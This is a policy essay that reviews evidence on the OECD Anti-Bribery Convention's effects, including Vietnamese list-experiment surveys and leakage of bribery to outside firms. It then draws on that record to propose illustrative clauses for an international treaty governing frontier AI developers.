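Jensen and Malesky avoided this problem with a list question in Vietnam's main annual business survey. They used seven rounds, published from 2010 to 2016, with 10,064 responses from foreign companies. Vietnam suited the study because 59 per cent of its foreign investors came from states in the Convention, mostly South Korea and Japan, while many of the others came from Taiwan, China and Singapore, which are outside it.

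The survey divided companies at random into two groups and asked how they had obtained their investment licence or registration. One group saw a list of three harmless activities: following the instructions on a website, hiring a local law or consulting firm, and looking for a local partner that was already registered. The other group's list added a fourth, paying an informal charge to speed things up. Managers reported how many of the activities they had done, but not which ones.

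Suppose each group has 100 managers. Those given the short list report 160 activities in total, and those given the long list report 185. Because the groups are otherwise alike, the extra 25 activities must be informal charges, so about 25 per cent of the companies paid one. Nobody can tell whether a particular manager who answered "two" works for one of those companies.

The actual averages were 1.629 and 1.882, which means that 25.3 per cent of the companies had paid a bribe to register. A similar question about government contracts gave 19.3 per cent. The method protects managers unless they report every activity on the long list, which few did. Its main drawback is that it is imprecise, so it needs large samples and gives estimates only for groups.

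### Companies from party and non-party states

Jensen and Malesky then compared companies that registered before 2010, when the Phase 3 reviews began, with those that registered afterwards. They left out companies that registered before 2005 because their managers might not remember the process well.

| Companies from | Paid a bribe, registered before Phase 3 | Paid a bribe, registered after it began |
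|---|---|---|
| Party states | 30% | about 22% |
| Non-party states | 21% | nearly 27% |

Bribery by companies from states that are party to the Convention fell by eight points, while bribery by other companies rose by about six, a difference of about 14 points. Jensen and Malesky estimate the difference at 19.3 points after adjusting for industry, size, ownership and other factors.

Only about five points of that figure represent a fall in bribery by companies from party states. In the same adjusted estimate, bribery by companies from non-party states rose by 14.4 points. The other three-quarters of the effect is an increase that companies from party states avoided, assuming that their bribery would otherwise have risen just as much. Jensen and Malesky think it would have, because Vietnam's entry into the World Trade Organization had created more opportunities for profitable corruption.

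Jensen and Malesky also divided the party states by whether each had investigated or punished any foreign bribery in the previous year. Companies from states with no enforcement bribed about as often as before. Among companies from states with some enforcement, bribery fell by about eight points. Jensen and Malesky report a 22.5-point reduction for this group, but their table shows that this figure is relative to companies from non-party states, whose bribery rose. One would expect a larger fall among companies from enforcing states if enforcement deters bribery, though the difference between the two groups of party states is smaller than the margin of error on either estimate.

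The evidence on government contracts is weaker. Companies from party states were about 14 percentage points less likely to pay kickbacks than those from other states, but the question covered only the previous year, so the result can't be compared with the period before Phase 3. The evidence that behaviour changed is therefore limited to payments for registration, which are usually less serious than bribes for a large public contract.

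### Whether peer review caused the change

The Vietnamese data provide little evidence that signing the Convention was enough to reduce bribery. The first group of companies registered between 2005 and 2009, when the Convention had been in force for roughly six to ten years, yet those from party states bribed more often than their competitors. They might have bribed even more without the Convention, but too few companies in the survey had registered before 1997 to test this.

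The timing of the later fall suggests that Phase 3 caused it, but other things changed at about the same time. Siemens paid its record American penalty in December 2008, and Britain passed the Bribery Act in 2010. Among British companies in the survey, bribery fell from 45 to 24 per cent. Jensen and Malesky treat 2010 as the turning point for every party, reasoning that companies could react once the Working Group had published its review schedule. If companies from party states came under any other new pressure that year, its effect would therefore look like an effect of peer review.

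Jensen and Malesky also compared companies from Japan and South Korea with companies from Taiwan and Singapore. Bribery by the Japanese and South Korean companies fell by 21 points relative to the others. Taiwan is a useful comparison because its dispute with China keeps it out of most international organisations, so its absence from the Convention is weak evidence of its attitude to bribery. Jensen and Malesky describe Japan and South Korea as states that barely enforced the Convention, and conclude that companies from the two countries feared for their reputations.

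This explanation is plausible but incomplete. By the OECD's count, only the United States and Germany had punished more foreign bribery schemes than South Korea by mid-2014. American prosecutors were also fining Japanese companies that Japan did not punish. A manager in Hanoi probably worried more about a compliance department that had read about those fines than about appearing in a Working Group report. Acorn and Allen also found that Phase 3 had almost no effect on enforcement, which is another reason to be cautious about how much of the change to credit to the reviews.

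### Whether bribery moved to other companies

In a shorter account of the study, Jensen and Malesky suggested several explanations for the surprising rise in bribery among companies from non-party states. Bribery might have been rising throughout Vietnam, or officials might have demanded more from companies outside the Convention to replace lost income. The Convention might also have driven out investors from party states and left some industries less competitive.

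*"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes* (Chapman, Jensen and colleagues, 2021) develops the last explanation into a formal model. Leakage occurs when a rule reduces a kind of conduct among those it binds but increases it among those it does not. In the model, companies decide whether to enter a market, and each earns less as more of them enter. They can try to enter honestly or pay extra for a bribe that guarantees access. A treaty makes bribery riskier for some companies, so fewer of those companies enter, and the market becomes more valuable to the others.

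In a hypothetical market, companies share profits of $12 million equally, and a bribe for access costs $3.5 million. If three companies from party states are already there, a newcomer would earn $3 million, less than the bribe. If the treaty keeps one of the three away, the newcomer would earn $4 million, enough to make the bribe profitable.

Chapman and colleagues tested parts of this model on eight rounds of the Vietnamese survey, from 2010 to 2017. After Phase 3 began, the share of new companies and capital from states that enforced the Convention fell, while the shares from non-party states and from parties with weak enforcement rose. Leakage can therefore also occur between parties, from those that enforce the Convention to those that enforce it weakly.

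This result also makes the earlier study harder to interpret. A company normally registers only once, so Jensen and Malesky were comparing different companies before and after 2010. Part of the fall in bribery may have occurred because some companies stayed out of Vietnam.

Chapman and colleagues also found that companies from enforcing states were more likely to hide bribes by subcontracting to Vietnamese firms. The list question could not detect this, because hiring a local law or consulting firm was one of the harmless activities on its list. If a company stopped paying officials directly and had its consultant pay them, the survey would record this evasion as a fall in bribery.

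### What happened to total bribery

*Did the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?*, the Duke Center for International Development's summary of the leakage study, reports that bribery rose enough among companies from non-party states to offset the fall among companies from party states. A rough calculation supports this. If companies from party states made up 59 per cent of investors throughout, the unadjusted figures imply that the share of all foreign companies paying bribes fell from 26 to 24 per cent, while the adjusted estimates imply a rise of about three percentage points. Neither change is large given the imprecision of the method, so total bribery may have stayed about the same even though companies from party states bribed less.

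Whether the Convention did any good in Vietnam depends on why companies from non-party states bribed more. If bribery was rising anyway, the Convention prevented the whole of that increase among companies from party states, and total bribery would have been higher without it. If the Convention caused the rise, its only benefit was the fall of five to eight points among companies from party states, and it increased bribery by others. The rise could be partly background trend and partly leakage caused by the Convention, but the same part cannot count as both, and the Vietnamese data cannot show how large each part was.

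### Evidence from documented cases worldwide

Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026), in *Unpacking Compliance and "Leakages" in International Regimes*, looked for the same pattern across 195 countries. They collected 1,445 alleged cases of cross-border bribery from 2000 to 2019 and identified the country whose authorities acted first in each. They kept only the 658 cases that first came to light outside the company's home state, because otherwise a country that prosecuted its own companies vigorously would have looked like the most corrupt.

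Six years after a country entered Phase 3, its companies had about one case a year fewer than expected from the trend elsewhere. Before Phase 3, the average was only 0.74 cases a year. Entering Phase 2 had no such effect, which supports the view that scrutiny of enforcement matters more than scrutiny of legislation.

To separate compliance from leakage, Crippa and colleagues measured how closely companies from Phase 3 countries competed with others in each foreign market. They assumed that none of the change was leakage where competition was low. The table gives the estimated change in cases per year for every 1,000 pairs of home and host countries.

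| Competition with companies outside Phase 3 | Total relative change | Attributed to compliance | Attributed to leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Medium | −1.0 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| High | −2.0 | −0.7 | +1.3 |

In the most competitive markets, the estimated increase in bribery by companies outside Phase 3 was nearly twice the reduction by companies inside it. But these estimates assume that Phase 3 reduced bribery by the same amount in every kind of market. If companies inside Phase 3 had been paying more bribes in highly competitive markets, and so cut more there, part of the effect attributed to companies outside it was actually a larger reduction by those inside.

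The choice of cases may also bias the results. If Phase 3 made home states more active, they would discover more of their own companies' bribes before anyone else did. Those cases would drop out of the data, and bribery would appear to fall. The results are therefore better evidence that bribery fell than of how much it fell.

Still, the study suggests that the Vietnamese pattern occurs elsewhere, although the balance will vary. Leakage is probably greater in Vietnam, which attracts many competing investors from both groups, than in a market where nearly all the serious bidders come from states that enforce the Convention. The growth of exporters outside the Convention, above all China, is making markets like Vietnam's more common.

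### Trade and investment

Trade figures offer indirect evidence, because companies that can no longer bribe may avoid markets where officials expect bribes. D'Souza (2009), in *The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention*, estimated the Convention's effect on trade using differences in when exporting countries implemented it and in how corrupt the importing countries were. Jensen and Malesky cite the published version of this work as evidence that the Convention reduced exports to highly corrupt countries. They also cite another study that found a similar fall in investment.

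Trade with a corrupt country can fall without bribery falling. Honest companies may leave because they fear liability for an agent's conduct, and a competitor from a non-party state may take over the business and pay the bribe. But in a moderately corrupt country, a company that can cite a strict law at home may find it easier to refuse a demand for a bribe and stay.

Later work has examined the effect of enforcement separately, including Paulus, Baxa and Michalíková's *Does Enforcement Of the Rules Against Foreign Bribery Discourage Exports?* (2020). Basarik Kasap's *Economic Analysis of OECD Anti-bribery Convention* (2024) also separates ratification from active enforcement, and challenges the common concern that the Convention harms exports to corrupt markets. Enforcement also appears to matter in the Vietnamese entry figures, where investment from weakly enforcing parties moved in the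 same direction as investment from non-parties.

### How investors reacted to the American pause

President Trump's order of February 2025 suddenly changed expectations of enforcement. In *Making Bribery Profitable Again?*, Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2025) studied the share prices of 261 companies that had previously faced FCPA investigations or enforcement. They predicted how each company's price would have moved without the order, using the shares of large companies with no FCPA history. They ran the same test on 236 similar multinationals that had never been FCPA targets.

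On the day of the order, the former targets' returns were 0.69 percentage points higher than predicted, which added about $39 billion to their combined market value. The researchers argue that if the FCPA had burdened all multinationals, as Trump claimed, all of them should have gained. The gains were concentrated among companies with an FCPA history, so the researchers conclude that investors expected risky business to become more profitable.

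Companies with investigations still open gained the most, according to *Investors saw less risk in 'corrupt' companies* (Rubenfeld, 2025). Part of the gain may therefore reflect investors' expectation that these companies would escape fines for past conduct, whether or not they would bribe in future. The study is good evidence that investors took American enforcement seriously, but we cannot tell from share prices whether companies have paid more bribes since the pause.

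Under the leakage model, the pause could affect total bribery less than it affects bribery by the companies it relieved. If those companies return to corrupt markets and bribe more, some of their competitors from non-party states may bribe less because it is less profitable. Researchers could test this long before court cases do by running another round of list questions and comparing companies that registered before February 2025 with those that registered after.

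## What the record implies for a treaty on AI developers' conduct abroad

An AI treaty could use the Convention's basic design, in which each state polices its own companies' conduct, including abroad, and the other parties check whether it does. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a joint diplomatic statement published in November, says that frontier models, the most capable AI systems, cross borders "in their development, deployment and impact". A developer can have its headquarters in one state, its computers in another and its users almost everywhere.

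### What existing texts ask of states

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of European states, opened the first binding AI treaty, the Framework Convention, for signature in September 2024. Eighteen countries and the European Union had signed it by March 2026, but it was not yet in force, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026).

The treaty applies to public authorities and to companies acting for them. A party must also "address risks and impacts" from all other companies, but it can do this either by applying the treaty's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it can change that choice at any time. Parties need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, and the treaty generally does not cover research on systems not yet available for use. A developer that trained a dangerous model and kept it in-house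 would mostly fall outside the treaty.

The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the Council's AI treaty does not cover public and private actors equally, as CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports. Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us*, calls the provision on companies a get-out clause and doubts that United Nations talks would produce a binding treaty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eight of the jurisdictions it studied had negotiated or signed the Council of Europe treaty, but that none had taken on a duty aimed at general-purpose models by doing so.

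Follow-up is also weak. Each party reports on its own measures within two years of joining and periodically after that. The parties meet to discuss problems and can make recommendations, and they settle disputes by negotiation. The treaty does not provide for visits or outside examiners, though the parties could add them through their rules of procedure. They must adopt those rules by consensus, so one reluctant state could block them. The treaty is stricter than the Anti-Bribery Convention in one respect, since it requires each party to have an independent oversight body with adequate powers, expertise and resources.

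*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify states instead of companies. To qualify, a state would have to adopt international standards in its law and show that it could reliably enforce them. Certified states would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could stop selling those states specialised chips. In a stronger version, a state would need these restrictions in its law to keep its certificate. Most treaties depend on some government volunteering to punish a violator. This scheme would make punishment the default, and the Anti-Bribery Convention has nothing comparable to it.

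Two drafts linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, go much further. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require each party to "prohibit and prevent" such development within its jurisdiction and to have a domestic agency that penalises banned research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

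*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a less drastic treaty. Above a computing threshold, developers would have to accept audits of their models, information security and governance. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable, according to the summary *New AI safety treaty paper out*.

Governments have agreed on much less. In July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty creating a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). In September, Singapore's foreign minister proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. He thought it was too late to ask for a pause but still useful to build institutions that set safeguards and standards (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*).

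### Which precedents the proposals use

No published AI proposal appears to use the Anti-Bribery Convention as its model. *Extinction Bounties*, a proposal on a personal website, comes closest. It cites the FCPA as an example of how the United States could enforce AI rules beyond its borders without a treaty, but it does not draw on the Convention's peer review.

Several authors use a close relative of the Working Group, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and evaluates whether each country applies them in practice. Trager and colleagues build on its example and those of the UN agencies for aviation and shipping. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) discusses the same three bodies as a more intrusive kind of oversight than setting standards alone. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* notes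 that the G7 itself created the FATF in 1989.

The seven clauses below are therefore inferences from the bribery record, and their wording is only illustrative.

### Seven clauses

An AI treaty should define a breach by something reviewers can check, such as training above a limit without a licence, and should not require proof of harm. The Working Group got Spain and Japan to fix their statutes because it could compare those statutes with a written standard. It had much more trouble judging whether prosecutors were trying hard enough. Intent would also be hard to prove, since a developer can always describe a forbidden project as ordinary research. Scher and colleagues deal with this by presuming that any unauthorised training above their limits aims at superintelligence.

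> Each party shall make it an offence to train an AI model above the limit in Annex 1 without a licence, or to release a licensed model before it passes the tests in Annex 2.

An AI treaty should make parent companies liable for the conduct of subsidiaries they control. In 2016, few parties to the Convention clearly held a parent company liable just because it controlled a subsidiary that bribed. Britain's failure-to-prevent offence is a better starting point, but the AI version should depend on control, so that it also covers a subsidiary acting for its own benefit. The penalty should also be large enough to matter to a developer. Germany's cap of €10 million would be trivial compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

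> A company commits an offence if an entity it controls, or anyone acting for it, breaches Article 1, unless the company proves it had adequate procedures to prevent the breach. The maximum fine shall be at least 10 per cent of the group's worldwide turnover.

**Nationality jurisdiction.** The Convention places only a conditional duty on states to establish jurisdiction over their nationals' bribery abroad, and Japan's law had a gap for bribes paid by foreign employees until 2024. An AI treaty should make the duty unconditional and close the gap between states that define a company's nationality by incorporation and those that use its headquarters. It should also let other states prosecute, because American cases against foreign companies made up for much of the inaction by those companies' home states. However, a state could use this power to enforce safety law against its rivals' developers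 while sparing its own.

> Each party shall have jurisdiction over companies formed under its law or managed from its territory, wherever the breach occurs, whoever commits it and whether or not it is an offence there. A party may also prosecute a foreign company whose breach causes serious harm on its territory.

Article 5 of the Convention bars governments from weighing national economic interest when they decide whether to enforce. Transparency International's *OECD Anti-Bribery Convention at 25* presents the article as an acknowledgement that governments will be tempted not to enforce. The article has two weaknesses. Britain avoided the bar in the BAE case by citing national security, and the American order of 2025 set a general policy, which is harder to challenge than a decision in a single case. Both problems would be worse for AI, because governments see frontier models as strategic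 assets. A complete ban on security arguments would probably keep the major powers out, so the treaty should instead require governments to support those arguments with the kind of evidence that the Working Group's examiners looked for in 2008.

> A party shall not take account of national economic interest, technological competition or relations with another state when it decides a case or sets general enforcement policy. A party that relies on national security shall show the reviewers the advice of its security agencies and the alternatives it considered.

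Under the Working Group's consensus-minus-one rule, a country cannot block a report on itself, which let the group publish harsh reports on Spain and Japan. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues does allow a veto at first. Its council starts with only the United States and China, and both must approve a challenge inspection, so either could block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues accept this because neither country is likely to join otherwise, and they rely partly on each country's own intelligence to detect violations by the other. The companion draft to the book lets a majority of a 15-member council order inspections, which is fairer but harder to negotiate.

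The treaty should also allow reviews at short notice, since the American pause of 2025 fell between two review cycles.

> The parties shall adopt findings, statements and measures concerning a party without that party's vote. An urgent review shall begin within 30 days of a request by any three parties.

Parties to the OECD convention report settlements voluntarily, and their data on investigations is patchy, so their enforcement records are hard to compare. An AI treaty should require parties to report both settlements and investigations, along with their hardware. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, would require states to report the amount and location of their large concentrations of advanced chips, with enough checking to expose undeclared sites.

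> Each party shall publish every year the licences it has granted and refused, the investigations it has opened and closed, its reasons for closing them, all penalties and settlements, and the number of staff who enforce the treaty. It shall report the location and capacity of large computing facilities to the treaty secretariat.

**Graduated measures with deadlines.** Japan left its jurisdiction gap open for years despite the Working Group's letters and missions. Each new step required a separate decision, and none had material consequences for Japan. An AI treaty could draw on the default rule of Trager and colleagues by letting measures escalate unless the parties vote to stop them.

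> If a party does not correct a serious failure within 60 days of a finding, the secretariat shall issue a public warning. After a further 60 days, the other parties shall suspend AI chip exports to it and sales of its developers' models, unless two-thirds of them decide otherwise.

### A parent in A, a training run in B, harm in C

An invented case shows how the clauses would work together. States A, B and C are all parties to the treaty, and Annex 1 sets the limit at 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer headquartered in state A has a subsidiary in state B. The subsidiary rents a data centre there and trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP without a licence. It sells access to the model online, and a criminal group uses the model to shut down hospital computers in state C.

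| State | Link to the case | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| B | The subsidiary trained the model there | Cut off the computing power, secure the model and prosecute the subsidiary |
| A | The parent controls the subsidiary | Make the parent withdraw all copies, investigate it and send evidence to B and C |
| C | The harm happened there | Share its evidence; it may also prosecute the criminals and the parent |

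B can act fastest because the chips are on its territory. But the parent may already have copied the model to its own servers in A, where B's police have no power. Unlike a host state whose leaders took bribes, C has a strong incentive to report the breach and hand over evidence.

Suppose A does nothing. Its regulator says that the parent gave no instructions, and its industry minister says that the developer is essential to the national economy. Under the second clause, the lack of instructions is no defence unless the parent proves that it had adequate procedures. The fourth clause rules out the minister's economic argument.

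C finds two other parties to support an urgent review, which starts within 30 days. The reviewers question A's regulator, and the parties adopt their findings without A's vote. If A still refuses, it receives a public warning after 60 days and loses access to chips and foreign customers 60 days later. Meanwhile, C can charge the parent company and seize any assets the company holds in C. A might continue to refuse, but its developer would lose revenue every month.

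Existing texts would achieve less. Under the Council of Europe's treaty, A could reply that it had chosen "other appropriate measures" for private companies, and C could ask for negotiations. The companion draft treaty does better because it makes each state responsible for the part of the work in its own jurisdiction. An example in its notes is a company in one state that hires a worker in a second to operate chips in a third. Under this draft, A would have to stop the funding and supervision, and B would have to stop the training. The draft would also prohibit the whole project, since the run is 300 times larger than the limit Scher and colleagues propose.

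### Where the analogy fails

Frontier AI development is concentrated in far fewer states than foreign trade, chiefly in the United States and China. When American prosecutors paused foreign-bribery enforcement in 2025, several other parties with active prosecutors could continue theirs. If the United States or China stopped enforcing an AI treaty, a large part of the industry would be free of it, and the other country would have little reason to keep restraining its own developers. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if only the United States paused development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They expected a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, to hold for perhaps a couple of years. This problem resembles the leakage that researchers found in Vietnam, but far more is at stake.

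The same concentration makes an AI treaty harder to bring into force. The treaty could adapt the export-share rule that governed the Anti-Bribery Convention's entry into force, and require ratification by states that host, say, 80 per cent of the computing power used for frontier training. If the United States and China each hosted more than a fifth, either could prevent the treaty from taking effect. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that their positions were moving further apart this year.

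Punishment may also come too late. If a case took as long as the average foreign bribery case that ended in 2013, a developer that broke the rules today would not be punished until early 2034, long after its model had become obsolete or the harm had been done. A late fine can still deter other companies. But while a state can recover the profits of a corrupt contract, it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied, and if the worst fears about superintelligence are right, everyone could be dead before any fine was imposed.

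Governments also disagree about what to forbid. The Convention extended a rule against bribery that OECD members already applied at home, but AI has no shared rule to extend. Scher and colleagues would ban a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, while Trager and colleagues, who suggested licensing above about 10²⁴ FLOP, would let a regulator decide. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, suggests additional safety measures only from around 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, according to The Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group unveils AI report*.

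*What exactly would an international AI treaty say?* argues that unsettled technical details need not stop governments from negotiating. That is reasonable for opening talks, and numbers that change can go in annexes, but a state cannot prosecute anyone under a limit that has not been set. The American position is a bigger obstacle than the missing limit. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, as *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* notes. Under the treaty, the United States would have to make it a crime to skip tests that are now voluntary.

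Under an AI treaty, an examiner from a rival power who visited an AI laboratory might learn a great deal of commercial or military value. Peer review for bribery does not carry this risk, because examiners from Brazil and South Africa could question Spanish prosecutors without learning anything of that kind. Trager and colleagues reduce the risk by having national regulators deal with the developers while the international body checks the regulators. Reviewers would then depend heavily on what a government tells them, as they do in the Working Group.

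### What makes AI easier to police

Frontier AI training is harder to hide than bribery, which in one important respect makes AI a better subject for a treaty. Training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain and use a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues propose to find the chips through sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers, intelligence and inspections. Because there are so few developers, reviewers could also look at how a regulator had treated each one, which would be impossible for the tens of thousands of companies that export.

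Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips, a standard AI processor, unmonitored. Such a cluster performs about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Even at full speed, it would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which they would ban training, so a company could hardly break the ban by accident or with one small cluster. The same cluster would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, above which training needs approval. A company could therefore evade the approval rule much more easily than the ban.

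This advantage will probably shrink. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power, and running a finished model takes far less than training it. The chips are also much better evidence of training than of what a developer does with a model afterwards. If a company sold an untested model abroad through a reseller, investigators would need contracts, emails and witnesses, much as they do in a bribery case.

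### Licensing, inspection and market access

These differences support the objection that home-state duties are the wrong tool. A state that gains from its developers' success has the same reason to spare them as it has to spare its exporters, and one failure could do much more damage. Three alternatives would rely less on prosecution after the event.

Licensing moves the decision ahead of training or release. Trager and colleagues would license frontier models, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. These data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. The idea has some support in the industry. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the developer Anthropic has proposed a testing regime like the US aviation regulator's. The Council on Foreign Relations'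 *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* expects that the industry and the administration could agree on a body like FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers.

Licensing solves the problem of timing, but the home state still grants the licences. A government that would not prosecute its leading developer could also approve that developer's models after a superficial test, and outsiders would find it hard to tell that the test was superficial. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a related criticism of a proposal by OpenAI, another developer. It says the least developed parts of the proposal are the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that the system depends on.

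International inspection would make a treaty less dependent on the home state. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) concludes from earlier security agreements that verification is essential, and cites the Biological Weapons Convention, whose lack of a formal verification system allowed some states to violate it. Inspectors could count chips and check how they are being used without waiting for a national prosecutor to open a case. But they could not punish a company or search its offices for evidence of who gave the orders, so they would still need a home state with the laws and staff to act on their findings.

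Restricting market access puts pressure on states that refuse. The United States can ban a country's airlines if that country's safety oversight falls below international standards, and Trager and colleagues want the same for AI. The United Nations University's *AI governance arbitrage* also proposes making transparency a condition for selling AI products. Such measures would probably work well against a medium-sized state whose developers need foreign customers and imported chips. They would work less well against the United States or China, which have large markets of their own, and Trager and colleagues accept that the stronger version of their scheme could collapse if a few key markets left.

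The bribery record supports combining these tools and giving each a narrower job. Licences and inspections should be the main means of prevention, because prosecutors are too slow. Home states would have a duty to do what inspectors cannot, such as punishing a parent company for a subsidiary's unlicensed training run, obtaining its internal records and sending them to the harmed state. Trade measures would give a reluctant government a reason to perform those duties. The hardest case would remain a model that a developer in the United States or China trains and uses only at home, since foreign customers could not boycott it and foreign prosecutors could not seize it. Only inspectors whom neither government could turn away would offer much protection in that case, and the US-China agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted does not provide for them.
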